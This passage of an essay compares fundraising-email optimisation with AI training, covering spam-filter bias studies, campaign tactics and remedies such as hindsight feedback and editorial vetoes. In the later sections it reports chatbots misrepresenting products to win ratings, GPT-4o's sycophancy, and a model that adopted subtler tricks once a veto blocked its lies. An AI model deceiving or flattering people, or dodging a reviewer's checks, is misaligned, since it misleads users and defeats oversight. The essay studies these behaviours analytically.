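An email provider can keep a message from the reader without anyone judging whether it is true. Filters rely heavily on how senders behave. Anti-spam companies run "spamtraps", addresses that belong to nobody and never sign up for anything, so a sender who writes to one has probably bought or harvested a list. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who heads the blocklist SURBL, told Krebs on Security (2025) that his company looks at "the mechanics" and doesn't care whether a message is about politics or Viagra.

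Email filters reduce misleading email only to the extent that its senders use bad lists or annoy recipients enough that they complain. Filters can also penalize an honest campaign that rents a bad list.

The best evidence on how spam filters treat campaign emails comes from Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. They opened 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up to the lists of 236 candidates, and collected about 318,000 emails between July and November 2020. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam. Yahoo's rate was about 14 percentage points higher for Democrats.

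The researchers then compared similar emails from the two parties, matching them in one comparison on features such as length, links, capital letters and whether the subject began with "Re:" or "Fwd:", and in others on topic. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison, so Republicans' heavier use of capitals or fake replies can't explain most of it. But the comparisons didn't account for the sender's reputation, including whether other people had marked its earlier emails as spam, and that may be the biggest factor in Gmail's filtering.

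Republicans took the study as proof of political bias. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022 and lost in 2024, and the FEC also rejected the charge, according to Spam Resource's *FTC* (2025). In August 2025, a Republican consulting firm complained that Gmail was flagging WinRed links. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson then warned Google that partisan filtering might break the law. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* called this a rehash of debunked claims.

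Krebs on Security likewise calls the 2022 study debunked and attributes it to political consultants, but computer scientists at North Carolina State University wrote it. The article criticizes how Republicans interpreted the study but identifies no error in its measurements. It also offers a better explanation of the gap. Two anti-spam companies found that WinRed's emails hit their spamtraps far more often than ActBlue's. Their data come from 2025, so they can't establish what caused the gap in 2020, but they show how a filter that ignores politics could still treat the parties very differently.

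WinRed's response suggests that filters don't always push senders to improve. Dijkxhoorn said the company asked why SURBL had flagged some of its addresses, then showed no interest in the likely causes and replied, "You are interfering with U.S. elections". Senders can also switch to text messages. A Utah family sued the Republican National Committee over texts that kept coming after they asked for them to stop. One member reported 27 messages from 25 numbers, despite 20 requests to stop.

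Gmail sent a larger share of each party's email to spam in weeks when that party sent more. Filters may have been penalizing volume, or both figures may have risen because the election was near. Even if filters do penalize volume, a campaign could still get more emails into the inbox by sending more. If it went from 10 emails a week to 20 and its spam rate rose from 60% to 70%, six emails would reach the inbox instead of four.

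Iqbal and colleagues also tested how recipients' actions affect spam filtering. Reading every email made almost no difference, but moving emails into or out of the spam folder had an effect, at least on Gmail. After the researchers repeatedly moved all campaign emails to spam, Gmail filtered 54% of Democratic emails and 84% of Republican ones. In accounts where they moved everything back to the inbox, it filtered none of the Democratic emails and 5% of the Republican ones.

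Filtering helps people who dislike the emails, but it may worsen the next test because, like list burnout, it leaves an audience that responds better to Megan. Chatbots have no equivalent outside filter, because replies normally go straight to the user from the company that trained the model.

### Measuring later, or asking a different question

A campaign can change how it measures an email's success instead of restricting the text. In 2025, the Democratic PAC EMILY's List began letting donors sign up to give at least $15 a month in exchange for fewer appeals. A donor who stays for a year is worth at least $180, so the PAC can see how much money it loses if one more alarming email makes people cancel. It doesn't appear to have published results. A campaign could game this measure by making it difficult to cancel or by counting on donors to forget that they signed up, which is how the pre-checked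 boxes raised some of their money.

Measuring donations over a longer period also misses harm to others unless it covers every sender. Suppose the email from Megan raises $10,800 more than the plain one, but its readers give $20,000 less to Democrats over the following year, of which $2,000 would have gone to Hart. After a year, Hart's campaign is still $8,800 ahead, but Democrats as a whole are $9,200 behind. ActBlue processes gifts to nearly all of these groups, so it could measure the wider loss, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure.

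AI researchers have tried asking for feedback after people know the consequences. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In one setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, and if the customer rates the advice immediately, the chatbot can earn a high rating by making a product sound suitable when it isn't. In the new method, the rater first sees a simulated outcome, such as the customer finding that the product lacks a feature they needed. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied with advice that served them worse. Training on hindsight ratings greatly reduced this problem, and in an online study the resulting models were also better at helping real people reach their goals.

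This removes the advantage of a lie that the user later discovers. A customer will notice that a television lacks a feature, but Dana will never find out whether anyone matched her $25. If Hart's campaign asked her a month later how she felt about the email, she might still rate it highly. Hindsight would help only if the campaign also told her whether the match had happened, and a campaign that had invented the match would be unlikely to do that. Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, users who took up smoking had a pleasant experience.

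Another approach is to rank content by what people say they want. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each user with the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Twitter's ranking showed more angry posts and more hostility toward the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers reranked posts by which ones users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may have shown people more posts that agreed with their views.

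A campaign could do the same by asking a sample of subscribers which of two emails they would rather receive. That should work against guilt and panic, which people respond to but dislike. It would work less well against deception, since a subscriber who believes in a fivefold match may be glad to hear of it. It also would not have prevented the flattery in GPT-4o, which users' choices between two replies appear to have encouraged. Those quick choices are stated preferences too, so the method's success depends heavily on whether people have had time to think and what they know when they answer.

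### A judge who can reject the winner

A separate reviewer can reject a message however well it tests. Candidates do this when they have to approve their own emails, and Joe Rospars described a "creative filter" that played the same role on the Obama campaign. Groups can also ask ActBlue to review a match or membership program before they launch it. OpenAI has promised to let concerns about deception and sycophancy block a model's release.

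Testing many drafts makes an editor's mistakes matter more, especially when false claims raise more money. Suppose Hart's writers produce 18 drafts, nine of which contain a false claim, and an editor catches 80% of the false ones. There is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through. If false drafts always raise more than honest ones, a false draft will win 87% of the tests, down from 100% without the editor. If false drafts have no advantage, one will win only about one test in six, down from half.

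The false drafts that pass are also the kinds this editor fails to recognize, and the writers will copy them. Similarly, the model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment began using subtler tricks when a veto blocked its lies.

A penalty for the sender may work better than a veto on a draft. Hart's writers can easily replace a rejected draft, so they can keep trying until something passes. If ActBlue removed Hart's campaign, the campaign would lose its main way of collecting small gifts, which gives it a reason to avoid messages that come close to breaking the rules. This works only if campaigns believe ActBlue would remove them. ActBlue has removed dozens of groups, but expelling the DCCC in an election year would be far harder, and Nelson said it was unclear whether ActBlue treats official committees differently from independent groups.

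Checking messages for banned claims is quick and fairly consistent, but it misses anything not on the list. The judge could instead ask whether the appeal would still work on someone who knew what the sender knows. That test covers much more but is harder to apply consistently, and ActBlue already struggles to be consistent about something as simple as a fake deadline.

A remedy's effect depends largely on the tactic. The table shows how each remedy would probably affect four tactics. These are inferences from how each one works, because nobody has tested the remedies against each other.

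| Tactic | ActBlue's rules | Total giving to all groups over several years | Donors' ratings once they know the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented match | Forbidden | Penalized if donors find out | Penalized if someone tells donors the truth |
| Midnight "goal" that the campaign set itself | Probably allowed | Penalized if readers tire of it | Probably penalized, since donors can see that nothing happened |
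| Guilt about not having given | Allowed | Penalized if readers leave | Probably penalized |
| Real poll, chosen because it is alarming | Allowed | Little effect | Little effect |

The alarming poll is the hardest to stop, because a fact-checker could object only by knowing which other polls the campaign had left out.
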